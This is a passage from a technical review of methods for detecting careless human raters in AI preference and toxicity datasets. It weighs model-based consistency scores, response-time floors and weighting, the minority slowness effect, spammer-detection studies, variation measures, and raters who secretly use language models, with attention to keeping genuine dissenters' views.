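The two methods flagged different people. Overlap here is the number of raters on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For Mistral-7B and CrowdTruth, it was 0.35 in Toxicity Ratings and 0.18 in VOICED. The language-model lists contained everyone who scored below the median. If CrowdTruth's list was also the lower half of its scores, two unrelated lists would overlap by 0.33 on average. On that assumption, the methods were essentially unrelated in Toxicity Ratings, and in VOICED the people ARTICLE flagged agreed with others more than average.

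ARTICLE therefore isn't just another way to measure agreement between raters, but the overlap would also be low if its scores were mostly noise. They are not entirely noise, because the lists from different language models overlapped by 0.60 to 0.68, so any two models shared at least three-quarters of the people they flagged. But the models may agree partly because they share assumptions about what people find offensive.

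### Does ARTICLE preserve minority views?

Dutta and colleagues say that their method preserves unusual views as long as they are consistent. This requires the model to recognize such a view from ten examples, and the evidence that models can do this is mixed. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, by Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), reports that language models can effectively predict individual raters' labels from examples. In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) substantially improved such predictions by giving the model a rater's earlier labels, demographic details and survey answers, whereas ARTICLE provides only the labels.

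Other results are less encouraging. *What Majority Labels Hide*, a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found that asking models to imitate a particular rater from a few examples did not consistently work better than asking for a label. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models, including Mistral-7B, on labelling toxic comments. Adding definitions, examples or both corrected only 34.8% of the models' original mistakes, and high-confidence mistakes were especially persistent. They measured mistakes against each dataset's own labels, not against an unusual rater's. But if a model's judgments of toxicity are hard to change, ten labels from a rater who judges toxicity differently may not change its predictions much.

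Rare views may be particularly hard to predict. *The Empty Chair* (2025) cites earlier work in which prompted models did worse at representing minority perspectives, though giving the models much more personal information helped. Models trained to predict individual preferences have the same difficulty. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested three existing methods on a benchmark of pairwise comparisons. They predicted 87% to 89% of choices correctly for users with common preferences, but only 34% to 70% for users with rare ones. Since guessing would get 50% right, the worst method was probably predicting the majority's preferences for people who held the opposite ones. The paper's own training method raised accuracy for the minority to 75%, so better training can narrow the gap.

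*When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) similarly found that a personalized model only partly captured a minority user's preferences, while a separate model trained for that user preserved them. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), about 70% of predictions on disputed posts matched the majority label, even when the model had a separate component for each rater. These models were trained, so their results don't transfer directly to a prompted model, but they had far more than ten labels to learn from.

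A low score may therefore mean that the rater is careless, or that the model predicts a more common view than the rater's. ARTICLE does not compare raters with one another, but its model learned from other people's writing what people usually find offensive, and that learned standard is another hidden norm.

The paper's examples illustrate both possibilities. One flagged rater marked "Can't wait to see you guys" as offensive and a crude sexual remark as inoffensive, which looks careless. Another rated two comments that opposed government control of abortion, marking a fairly mild one as offensive and one that called religious opponents of abortion "crazies" as inoffensive. Dutta and colleagues present this as a contradiction because the comments take the same position. But the milder comment also expressed doubts about abortion itself, and a committed supporter of abortion rights might have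 found that more offensive than an insult to the other side. The researchers concede that their method can't yet reliably distinguish justified disagreement from real inconsistency.

A developer could test how much the ten examples contribute by rerunning the prediction with ten labels from a different rater. If a rater's own labels predict their remaining answers much better than the other rater's labels do, their answers follow a pattern that the model can detect, even if the F1 score is low. If both sets of labels work equally well, the score mainly measures how closely the rater's answers match the model's default predictions, and a low score is not a good reason to remove the rater.

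## Reading response times

A developer can use response times to discard answers given too fast for the rater to have read the outputs, or to estimate how strongly a rater prefers one output to the other. Both uses need only the rater's own timings, but they affect dissenters differently, because people tend to give minority answers more slowly than majority ones.

### Setting a speed floor

Survey researchers often use a fixed number of seconds per item as the cutoff for careless answering. In *Detecting and Deterring Insufficient Effort Responding to Surveys* (2012), Jason Huang and colleagues used two seconds, reasoning that people were unlikely to read and answer an item any faster. In 2017 Dustin Wood and colleagues suggested one second, because people who went faster than that gave less consistent answers to similar items. The one-second cutoff is better justified because it is based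 on a link between speed and a separate sign of carelessness.

Both rules were meant for short statements. A person who answers a ten-word item in two seconds has read at 300 words per minute or more, which is quick but possible. Two chatbot answers may total 400 words, and reading them in two seconds would require a speed of 12,000 words per minute. A developer who copies the two-second rule will catch only raters who click almost as soon as the page opens. Converting the rules into reading speeds makes more sense.

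| Rule | Floor for a 400-word pair | Reading speed at the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Two seconds per item | 2 seconds | 12,000 words per minute |
| Two seconds per ten words | 80 seconds | 300 words per minute |
| One second per ten words | 40 seconds | 600 words per minute |
| Half the reading time of a rater who reads 250 words per minute | 48 seconds | 500 words per minute |

In a 2019 review of reading studies, Marc Brysbaert estimated the average reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words per minute, so an average reader needs about 100 seconds for 400 words. Some careful people read faster than 300 words per minute, and an 80-second minimum for the same text would flag them.

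A floor based on each rater's own reading speed is fairer. The developer can measure that speed by timing the rater on a passage of known length, then asking a question that only someone who had read it could answer. Without the question, a careless rater could rush through the passage, appear to read at 1,000 words per minute, and get a floor of only 12 seconds.

The developer can also estimate reading speed from the ratings themselves. Suppose a rater typically takes 60 seconds on 200-word pairs and 108 seconds on 400-word pairs. The extra 200 words took 48 seconds, which is 250 words per minute, and the remaining 12 seconds went on deciding and clicking. Reading all 400 words takes this rater 96 seconds, so a floor at half the reading time is 48 seconds. The same rule gives a floor of 80 seconds for someone who reads 150 words per minute and 34 seconds for someone who reads 350.

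The link between length and time is informative in itself. A careful rater usually takes longer over longer pairs, while a random clicker's times have no reason to grow with the word count. But neither this check nor the floor will catch a careless rater who watches television for two minutes before each click. (How well timing catches people whom researchers told to answer carelessly comes up later, with the choice of cut-offs.)

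### Innocent reasons for fast and slow answers

Careful raters sometimes answer without reading everything. A chemist may spot a dangerous error in the first line of an output. One output may be in the wrong language or refuse a harmless request, so the rater can decide at a glance. A rater who recognizes a repeated comparison may also answer immediately, so the developer should leave repeats out of the speed check. If several comparisons share a prompt, the word count should include the prompt only the first time it appears.

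A dissenter whose rating can be settled by one criterion may respond especially fast. Someone who rejects any output that jokes about religion can stop reading at the joke, while other raters read on and weigh the rest.

The developer should count how often a rater answers below the floor instead of reacting to a single fast answer. Suppose a careful rater answers below the floor 5% of the time, for good reason. If these answers occur independently, the chance of eight or more in 50 comparisons is about 0.3%. A rater who rushes through a third of the comparisons will almost certainly have at least eight.

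Slow answers are even harder to interpret. The rater may be working in a second language, looking up a fact, or answering the door. A 20-minute interruption adds 24 seconds to a rater's average over 50 comparisons, so the median is a better summary. A long time on the page is little reason to discard an answer, since it doesn't show that the rater failed to read.

### Why clear preferences are faster

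Psychologists often explain the link between speed and preference with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a running score starts at zero when a rater begins weighing output A against output B. Evidence for A raises the score and evidence for B lowers it. The score's average rate of change, v, is called the drift. It is positive if the rater prefers A, negative if the rater prefers B, and further from zero the stronger the preference. Random noise also moves the score. The rater chooses A if the score reaches +b and B if it reaches −b. The threshold, b, represents caution, because a rater with a higher threshold waits for more evidence.

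Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the two formulas that follow from this model:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

average decision time = (b / v) × tanh(bv).

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as bv grows. When the rater has no preference, v is 0 and the average decision time is b². The recorded time also includes the time needed to take in the options, which the model adds separately.

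These formulas connect decision times to the flip rates and self-agreement in earlier sections. The table assumes that every rater has the same threshold.

| Chance of making the usual choice | Expected self-agreement | Average decision time, compared with having no preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 73% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 43% |

Changing v to −v reverses the rater's preference but leaves the decision time unchanged, so in the model a dissenter decides exactly as fast as a majority rater whose view is equally firm.

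Under the model, response times can also separate two kinds of rater that repeated comparisons can't. A random clicker and a careful rater who finds two outputs equally good both have a self-agreement of 0.5. But the clicker answers quickly because their threshold is close to zero, while the careful rater has a normal threshold and answers slowly. Low self-agreement combined with very fast answers is therefore better evidence of carelessness than low self-agreement alone.

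Comparing speeds between people is riskier, because caution also slows them down. Suppose two raters have the same preference, with v = 1, but one has a threshold of 1 and the other 2. The more cautious rater makes the usual choice 98% of the time instead of 88%, and takes two and a half times as long. Someone who looked only at the times would wrongly conclude that the more cautious rater had a weaker preference.

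### Adding response times to preference learning

Recent methods use response times to learn more from each choice. If a person always chooses A over B and C over D, the choices alone can't show which preference is stronger. Li and colleagues divide the average choice, coded as +1 or −1, by the average decision time. If the first choice takes 10 seconds on average and the second takes 20, the results are 0.10 and 0.05, so the first preference appears twice as strong.

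Li and colleagues tested the method in simulations based on three datasets of real choices and response times. For each participant, they estimated the model's parameters and then simulated a search for that person's favourite option within a time limit. Using response times reduced the number of wrong answers. The method suits dissenters fairly well because it estimates each person's preferences separately, and a person's threshold affects all of that person's estimates in the same way. But they warn that it needs reliable timings, which may be hard to get from crowd workers whose attention varies.

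In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) extend the approach to other models of decision-making. They apply it to an experiment in which people chose between receiving money sooner or later, and report that response times helped predict the choices. They also point out that many experiments already store time stamps, even if nobody planned to analyse them.

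Other methods pool data from many raters, as developers usually do when training a reward model. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a training objective that tolerates errors in the estimated response times. In tests on pairs of generated images, training with this objective produced more accurate reward models than training on choices alone. But they simulated both the choices and the times using a drift-diffusion model, so the tests don't show whether real raters' times would help. They also assume that people's preferences differ only in ways captured by the data given to the model, so a dissenter's choices are treated as unlikely outcomes of the shared preference.

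In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) aim to estimate the average strength of preference in an anonymous population whose members' preferences differ, even if each person makes only one choice. This can help a minority with strong preferences. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A with a drift of 1, and 40% prefer B with a drift of 2, all with a threshold of 1. About 54% of choices will favour A, but the average drift favours B. The method can detect the minority's stronger preference because they will decide, on average, in less than two-thirds of the majority's time.

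The method counts a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, multiplies each by a weight that depends on its response time, and averages the results. The weights fall steeply as the time increases. With a threshold of 1, the published formula gives these values:

| Response time, compared with the average for someone with no preference | Weight |
|---|---|
| A quarter | 3.0 |
| Half | 1.0 |
| Equal | 0.16 |
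| Twice | 0.004 |

If the model is correct, these weights recover the true average. But the model assumes that all raters share one threshold, although the developer doesn't need to know its value. If someone answers slowly because they are cautious, interrupted, or reading in a second language, their answer will get almost no weight. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may differ between raters and over time, and discuss possible adjustments.

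Echenique and colleagues tested this on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger sum later. They first estimated each person's preferences from their choices and used the average as the target. They then tried to recover that average from anonymous samples of up to 5,000 choices. On a measure where 1 means that the estimated and target preferences point in exactly the same direction, their estimates scored about 0.998 with response times and 0.993 to 0.994 without them. The gain is small, and the task involved far less reading than a pair of chatbot answers would.

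*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) is the only one of these studies to use real response times from chatbot comparisons, and it found no benefit. The method ranks each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the faster ones. Because it compares times only within a rater, it doesn't matter if some people are slower than others. With simulated times, however, the method matched ordinary training with only 61% to 83% as much data.

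They then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared chatbot answers and four people judged each pair. Even after they grouped the comparisons by length, response times were not a useful signal of preference strength. One possible reason is that raters also had to explain their choices and judge several other qualities, which added to the recorded time. Developers could get cleaner timings by recording when the rater first chooses an output, before any further questions.

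Agreement among the four raters worked much better, improving the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. But agreement is a norm-based index, so it treats a preference as weak whenever raters are divided, even if both sides feel strongly. Asking raters whether their preference was clear or slight gave a gain of only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

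### Minority answers take longer

In 2003 the psychologist John Bassili reported that people take longer to express minority opinions than majority ones, and that the gap grows with the size of the majority. He called this the minority slowness effect. He found it even when people said whether they liked everyday things such as garlic and fortune cookies. Bassili attributed the effect to people hesitating to depart from what they believe most others think. In 2013 Michael Huge and Carroll Glynn found the same pattern when people said whether they liked political and non-political objects shown in pictures. The effect was larger for political objects, but not significantly so.

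Koriat, Adiv and Schwarz (2016), in *Views That Are Shared With Others...*, combined Huge and Glynn's results with those of seven other experiments. Participants in those seven experiments worked alone and chose between two answers to each item. Some items asked about beliefs, attitudes or personal preferences, and others asked which of two lines was longer or whether an avocado is a fruit. The researchers defined the majority answer as the one most participants gave, whether or not it was correct.

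Koriat and colleagues found that majority answers took 4.25 seconds on average and minority answers took 4.93, or 16% longer, after adjusting for differences in overall speed between people. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, a small-to-medium effect, when they compared each person's majority answers with the same person's minority answers, and 0.58 when they compared people who gave different answers to the same item. Participants were also less confident in their minority answers.

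Minority answers took 0.46 seconds longer on the socially sensitive tasks, which asked for opinions, and 0.74 seconds longer on the neutral ones, which asked for judgments about lines and shapes. If social pressure were the main cause, the gap should have been wider for opinions. Koriat and colleagues don't deny that social pressure can slow people down, but they argue that the effect would appear without it.

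They suggest that people answer by drawing a few considerations from a pool they largely share with others. In a simple version of their model, a person stops when three considerations in a row favour the same answer, or after seven in total, and then chooses the answer with more support. If 70% of the pool favours A, the person will choose A about 86% of the time, after an average of 4.7 considerations, and B about 14% of the time, after an average of 5.5. Choosing B takes longer because considerations favouring it are rarer, so a run of three is less likely.

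Paid raters may feel more social pressure than these participants did. If a company scores raters by their agreement with others, a rater has a financial reason to hesitate before giving an unusual answer. That hesitation would then come from the company's scoring, not from a weaker preference.

A weighting method would treat both kinds of slowness alike. In Echenique and colleagues' formula, if a majority answer takes half as long as the average for someone with no preference, an answer that takes 16% longer than that majority answer receives about 26% less weight. Ranking times within each rater, as Kaufmann and colleagues do, wouldn't prevent this, because the difference in time also appears between the same person's majority and minority answers.

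### Whether dissenters repeat themselves less often

Self-agreement would be a less neutral test if people were also less likely to repeat minority answers. In six of the experiments, Koriat and colleagues showed participants the same items five to seven times. The answers one person chose consistently were also the ones other people chose more often. So minority answers appear to be less stable on average, though this correlation doesn't show by how much.

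This could happen even if dissenters are as consistent as everyone else, because some minority answers come from majority raters who slipped. In the divided population described earlier, where everyone has the same flip rate, raters who choose A choose it again 88% of the time, but raters who choose B do so only 65% of the time, because nearly a third of B choices are slips by people who usually prefer A.

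Slips can also make minority answers slower on average, even when dissenters are no slower than the majority. Suppose half of each group has firm preferences and makes its usual choice 99% of the time, while the other half does so only 70% of the time. The drift-diffusion model then predicts that minority answers will take about 17% longer than majority answers. This is because most slips come from people with weak preferences, who are slow whichever side they are on, and slips make up a larger share of minority answers.

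In the repeated experiments, people also gave their usual answer faster and more confidently than the one they rarely chose. For beliefs, attitudes and personal preferences, confidence depended more on how consistently a person gave an answer than on how many other people gave it. For personal preferences, consistency predicted confidence even when agreement with others was held constant, so someone with an unusual but settled taste may be quite sure of it.

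A developer can test whether dissenters are less consistent by showing some comparisons three times and checking how often raters who gave the same answer twice give it again. In the divided population, they do so about 90% of the time after two choices of A and 86% after two choices of B, so most of the original gap disappears. If a wide gap remained in real data, it would probably be because dissenters hold their views less firmly on those items. A self-agreement test using the same items would then flag too many dissenters.

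### Which use of speed is safer

Setting a low minimum response time is the safer way to use response times for dissenters. If they take longer than other raters, fewer of their answers will fall below the minimum. The main exception is a dissenter who can decide from a single detail, and allowing some fast answers reduces the risk of that rater being flagged.

Weighting by speed is harder to justify. It gives more weight to dissenters who hold strong views and answer quickly, but less to those who answer slowly because they are cautious, anxious about disagreeing, or reading in a second language. Speed weighting could be useful if response times in real chatbot comparisons tracked preference strength equally well for majority and minority answers, but the MultiPref results give little reason to assume they do.

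Slow answers can help a developer choose which comparisons to repeat. Koriat and colleagues found that the speed of a person's first answer predicted whether they would give it again. When a rater gives a minority answer slowly, it is better to ask again later to find out how firm the answer is than to reduce its weight.

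## Careless raters whose answers are consistent

Repeats, cycles and paraphrase pairs all detect answers that change when they shouldn't. A rater who applies one rule to every item never changes answers in this way, even if the rule has nothing to do with the content. Other raters read every word but lie or answer a different question from the one the developer asked. The table uses an assumed flip rate of 0.1 for raters who read carefully.

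| Rater | Consistent answers on plain repeats | Design change | Consistent answers after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every item the top score | 100% | Reverse the question | 0% |
| Always picks the output on the left | 100% | Swap the sides | 0% |
| Always picks the longer output | 100% | Repeat pairs of equal length | About 50% |
| Reads carefully but thinks the task is to pick the worse output | 82% | Add a block that asks for the worse output | 18% |
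| Reads carefully but misunderstands the criterion | 82% | Ask for written reasons | 82% |
| Reads carefully but lies | 82% | Limit each person's share of the data | 82% |

### Rules that ignore the content

Someone who rates every output 5 out of 5 for helpfulness also passes a check with paraphrase pairs. If the developer asks how *unhelpful* the outputs are, this rater gives 5 again and contradicts the earlier scores. A rater who always picks the middle of the scale passes this second check, but has no middle option when forced to choose between two outputs.

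A rater who always picks the longer output is harder to catch. Swapping sides, rewording questions and counting cycles don't expose this rule, and a minimum response time catches it only if the rater hurries. The rule doesn't apply when both outputs are the same length, so the rater has to read or guess, and guessing lowers self-agreement on those pairs to about 50%. A careful rater who values detail will still have a preference and will usually repeat it.

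The developer can also count how often each rater picks the longer output. A careful rater who picks it 80% of the time has only about a 1 in 800 chance of picking it in all of 30 comparisons. If a rater does, the developer has good reason to show them some pairs of equal length. Those pairs won't catch someone who picks whichever output has more bullet points, and a developer can't match outputs on every visible feature.

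### Misreadings and false positions

A rater who mistakenly thinks the task is to pick the worse output will probably pick it again in a block that explicitly asks for the worse one. The rater's choices in the two blocks will then mostly match, when they should be opposites. The new instruction may also alert the rater to the mistake, which is just as useful.

Reversing the question doesn't expose a rater who misunderstands the criterion, however, because the rater misunderstands the reversed question in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, and each can answer consistently for weeks. They conclude that consistency checks alone can't detect this, and that it needs a different remedy from a real difference in values. The developer should rewrite the question if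 raters understand it differently, but keep both views if they understand it alike and still disagree.

Written reasons can show whether a consistent rater is dissenting on principle or being careless. The raters for *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI assistants handle private information, had to explain every preference. They also marked separately whether each output leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, which left them less room to apply their own definitions of "better". A language model scored how specific the explanations were, and the researchers reviewed raters with many poor explanations before removing anyone. A specific reason is good evidence that the rater read the outputs, but the rater may still have misunderstood the criterion. For example, "this one gives more facts" is specific but may reflect a misunderstanding of "helpful". A reviewer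 has to check whether the reason addresses the criterion, without marking it down because they disagree with it.

A rater who reads carefully but lies about their position can pass every within-rater check and invent plausible reasons. The practical defence is to limit how much one person can contribute. If 200 accounts each judge a comparison once, a liar with one account changes the result by half a percentage point, while a liar with 20 changes it by ten points. Multiple accounts are a realistic worry. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and found that 40.8% of participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, had closely related internet addresses, compared with none from Prolific. They say this may indicate coordination, though people who share a network could also have similar addresses.

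### How real spammers answer

Random clickers are the easiest careless raters for a repeat test to catch, so it matters how common they are. The best evidence comes from *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025). The researchers looked for datasets that still contained answers from spammers, meaning raters whom the datasets' creators had rejected for poor work. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered were usable. In one, DICES-350, 123 people judged whether each of 350 chatbot conversations was safe, and the creators had marked 19 of them as spammers. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them marked as spammers, answered 16 survey questions about their work on a seven-point scale.

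The researchers tested three ways of scoring raters, all based on other people's answers. MACE is a statistical model that estimates each rater's competence, the probability that they give the true answer. It assumes that when raters don't do this, they draw an answer from a personal distribution that doesn't depend on the item. CrowdTruth multiplies a rater's agreement with other individuals by their agreement with the group's combined answer, giving less weight to ambiguous items. The third score was a rater's average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, with every other rater. For each method, the researchers removed progressively more of the lowest-scoring raters and compared the results with those from removing raters at random.

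They measured accuracy as the share of all raters whom a method classified correctly. Removing nobody scores 85% on DICES-350 and 81% on the survey, because most raters weren't spammers. Removing a spammer raises the score, and removing anyone else lowers it by the same amount. On the survey, no method beat removing nobody at any cut-off, so at least half of the people removed at each one were not marked as spammers. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa did better than removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and were most accurate at 2% to 4%, while CrowdTruth quickly did worse than removing nobody.

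The researchers also compared each item's average answer after filtering with the average among raters who weren't marked as spammers. Beyond about 5% of raters removed, every method moved the data away from that average, and on DICES-350 CrowdTruth did so much faster than the others. CrowdTruth also removed the most variety in the answers. But stopping at 5% would remove only six people in DICES-350 and ten in the survey, leaving at least 13 and 30 spammers respectively.

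Most spammers had scores and answer patterns like everyone else's. Those who stood out, most clearly in DICES-350, gave unusually fixed answers. The researchers then added artificial spammers to test each method. All three methods did well against spammers who answered at random. Kappa and CrowdTruth failed on both datasets against spammers who always gave the dataset's most common answer, because such spammers agree with others fairly often. MACE caught all of these in DICES-350 but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so they looked perfectly competent.

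The finding about fixed answers is partly built into the data, because identical answers were one of the signs used to identify spammers. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, removed raters for signs such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that some of the spammer labels may be wrong.

The study tested norm-based filters, so it doesn't show how well within-rater checks work, but it suggests where they would fail. The spammers who gave fixed answers would have had nearly perfect self-agreement. Those who resembled other raters may be easier to catch with these checks, because someone can produce a normal mix of answers while ignoring the content. Suppose someone clicks at random without reading, choosing "safe" 60% of the time, "unsafe" 33% and "unsure" the rest. This person would repeat their own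 answer on the same item only about 47% of the time.

### Measuring variation as well as stability

Fixed responders pass tests of stability, so a developer also needs to measure whether a rater's answers vary. Entropy measures how evenly a rater spreads their answers over the available options:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers that went to option i. It is 0 for someone who always gives the same answer and 1.58 for someone who uses three options equally often. The raters whom Aroyo and colleagues kept gave just over 60% "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure" answers overall, a mix with an entropy of about 1.2. Random clickers tend to score higher than careful raters, so high entropy is no evidence of care.

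Entropy also ignores the order of the answers. Suppose a rater judges 100 comparisons carefully, choosing each side half the time, and then clicks left for the last 50. The entropy falls only from 1 to 0.92, but the longest run of identical answers is at least 50, which is much easier to notice. If the developer assigns sides at random, fewer than one careful rater in 200 will choose the same side 15 times in a row during 150 comparisons. The same is true of dissenters, because the sides are unrelated to anyone's views. A rater who cycles through the options in order has high entropy and no long runs, but repeating comparisons at varying intervals will expose the pattern.

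Even a careful rater can give the same answer many times in a row on a rating scale. A careful rater who considers 90% of 350 conversations safe can expect to rate nearly 40 in a row as safe at some point.

The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio in 2003 for assessing experts when nobody knows the right answers. A good judge should respond differently to different items and similarly to the same item each time, so the ratio divides discrimination by inconsistency. When a rater scores each item twice, discrimination is twice the variance of the item averages, and inconsistency is half the squared difference between an item's two scores, averaged over the items.

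Here are six imaginary raters who scored four outputs for harm from 0 to 10, twice each.

| Rater | Scores for the four outputs | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful majority rater | 1, 2 / 3, 4 / 6, 7 / 8, 9 | 19.33 | 0.5 | 38.7 |
| Careful dissenter | 9, 8 / 7, 6 / 4, 3 / 2, 1 | 19.33 | 0.5 | 38.7 |
| Careful lenient rater | 0, 0 / 0, 0 / 1, 1 / 2, 1 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 9.0 |
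| Nearly fixed responder | 5, 5 / 5, 5 / 5, 5 / 5, 6 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.0 |
| Random clicker | 2, 7 / 9, 4 / 5, 1 / 3, 8 | 4.46 | 11.38 | 0.4 |
| Fixed responder | 5, 5 / 5, 5 / 5, 5 / 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

The dissenter scores exactly as well as the majority rater. The lenient rater uses only the bottom of the scale but still scores well above the nearly fixed responder, even though both raters' two scores for the same item differ by the same amount. Four items are too few in practice, because about one random clicker in 20 would score above 6.6 by luck. With 20 items, that cutoff falls to about 2.1. As with cycle counts, dissenters who see little difference between the chosen items will score lower.

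A high ratio doesn't show that the judgments are right. In experiments on tasks with known answers, the ratio correlated only moderately with accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.46 for 20 students doing mental arithmetic and 0.68 for 12 golfers putting at a target. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. The groups' ratios did not differ significantly. A rater who varies their answers by an irrelevant rule, such as giving longer outputs higher scores, also gets a high ratio.

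### A rater who finds everything harmless

Measures of variation can wrongly flag a careful rater who believes none of the items is harmful. In DICES-350, this rater would have looked just like the people removed for giving every conversation the same label.

A rater who sincerely judged every conversation safe would need an extreme view. People had deliberately tried to provoke the chatbot in these conversations, and the researchers' experts classed the harm in about a fifth of them as extreme. Raters answered 16 questions about possible problems in each conversation, and a single "yes" meant it was rated unsafe. Rating all 350 conversations safe therefore required 5,600 answers of "no". Someone who thought even 1% of conversations unsafe would produce that record only about 3% of the time.

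But in 30% of the conversations, most raters said "safe" when an expert said "unsafe". It wouldn't be surprising if a few raters were even more lenient, and a developer who treated zero entropy as proof of carelessness would lose their answers.

A reversed question can help distinguish a rater who sincerely considers the replies harmless from one who always clicks "no". When asked whether each reply is acceptable, the sincere rater switches to "yes", while the other still clicks "no". A careless rater who reads the question but skips the conversation can switch too, so the developer should also ask which of two conversations is worse. Many people who consider both harmless can still rank them, and will usually give the same ranking twice. If the rater sees no difference, a question about what the user asked for will at least show whether they read the conversation. Neither the comparison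 nor the factual question requires the rater to call anything harmful.

### Answers from a language model

A rater can also hand the task to a language model, whose answers depend on the content but don't express the rater's view. Xu and Malkin recruited 250 people in July and August 2025 and recorded when they copied and pasted text. They suspected someone of using a model if the person admitted it or showed a telling pattern, such as copying text from the survey and pasting in text from elsewhere. In the five-minute version of the survey, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, but they had no way to confirm these suspicions.

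Other estimates also vary widely. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific study showed signs of possible language model use. Xu and Malkin describe the signs as copying or pasting text, and treat the figure as an upper limit. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers from language models. Most of this evidence concerns written answers, and people may use models less when they only have to click.

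Language models can easily pass a test of self-agreement. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that an automated judge, deciding repeatedly whether responses met particular criteria, agreed with itself 94.9% of the time on average and 88.9% on uncertain criteria. If a model agreed with itself as often on pairwise comparisons, the earlier ten-repeat test would flag a rater who relied on the model about 0.1% of the time, or 2% on uncertain cases, compared with 9% for careful people. This consistency does not show that the model is right. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that answering any question about an automated judge itself requires known correct answers or varied phrasings.

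Speed is an unreliable sign of model use. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed model use, 28 cited unusually fast work as a signal. But Xu and Malkin found that suspected users took longer, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six for everyone else. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it doesn't suggest that a minimum completion time would catch them.

Model answers may be easier to notice across raters, because they tend to be alike. Xu and Malkin found that suspected model users' written answers were closer to one another in meaning than other people's were. In *TaP* (2025), language models comparing pairs of chatbot responses agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, while human agreement approached 80%. But unusually high agreement is a norm-based signal, and could just as well come from a careful person with common views. The uniformity also makes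 disagreement harder to study, since a dissenter who hands the task to a model may submit the model's opinion instead of their own.

Ordinary checks may still catch some of these people. Only 67.4% of suspected chatbot users passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 90.9% of others, even though Xu and Malkin got correct answers to it from the chatbots they tried. They suggest that some people used a model for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading. If so, repeated and reversed questions would still detect carelessness in the clicked answers.

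Asking raters not to use a model takes almost no effort. Xu and Malkin found no suspected model users in a Prolific group that received this request, compared with four of 50 in a group that didn't, but the difference could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk had mixed results. Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of people may still have used a model, and 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

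Records of copying and pasting can wrongly flag careful raters too. A rater working in a second language may copy the outputs into a translator and paste back a translated reason. A developer can reduce this problem by saying which tools are allowed, asking raters what they used, and promising that the answer won't affect their pay. Raters may still not answer honestly. Xu and Malkin made that promise, and every Prolific participant, including those they suspected, denied using a model.

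## Combining the signals and choosing a cut-off

No single check finds every kind of careless rater, so researchers usually recommend combining several, as *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding* explains. But every added check gives careful raters another chance to fail, so the developer needs to know how accurate the checks are and how many raters are likely to be careless.

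### Experiments with instructed carelessness

Researchers rarely know which people in a dataset were careless, so it is hard to measure how well a check works. Goldammer and colleagues dealt with this in five experiments by telling some participants to answer carelessly. In Study 1, 357 young conscripts watched a five-minute video of an actor playing a candidate for non-commissioned officer, then rated his personality on 60 items. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer all the items carefully, only the last third carelessly, or all of them carelessly. Both careless groups had to finish quickly without getting caught.

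The researchers summarized each measure's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of careless people a measure catches against its false-positive rate, as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen careless person gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen careful one, so it is 0.5 for a measure no better than chance and 1 for a perfect measure.

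The table gives the AUC for partly careless people, then for fully careless people. "Chance" means the AUC did not differ reliably from 0.5. Variability is the standard deviation of a person's answers. Mahalanobis distance, a norm-based index, measures how far a person's whole pattern of answers lies from the average, allowing for correlations between items.

| Measure | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 4 | Study 5 |
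|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal reliability | 0.86 / 0.88 | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.93 | 0.81 / 0.93 |
| Average response time | 0.68 / 0.87 | chance / 0.85 | 0.69 / 0.91 | 0.68 / 0.92 |
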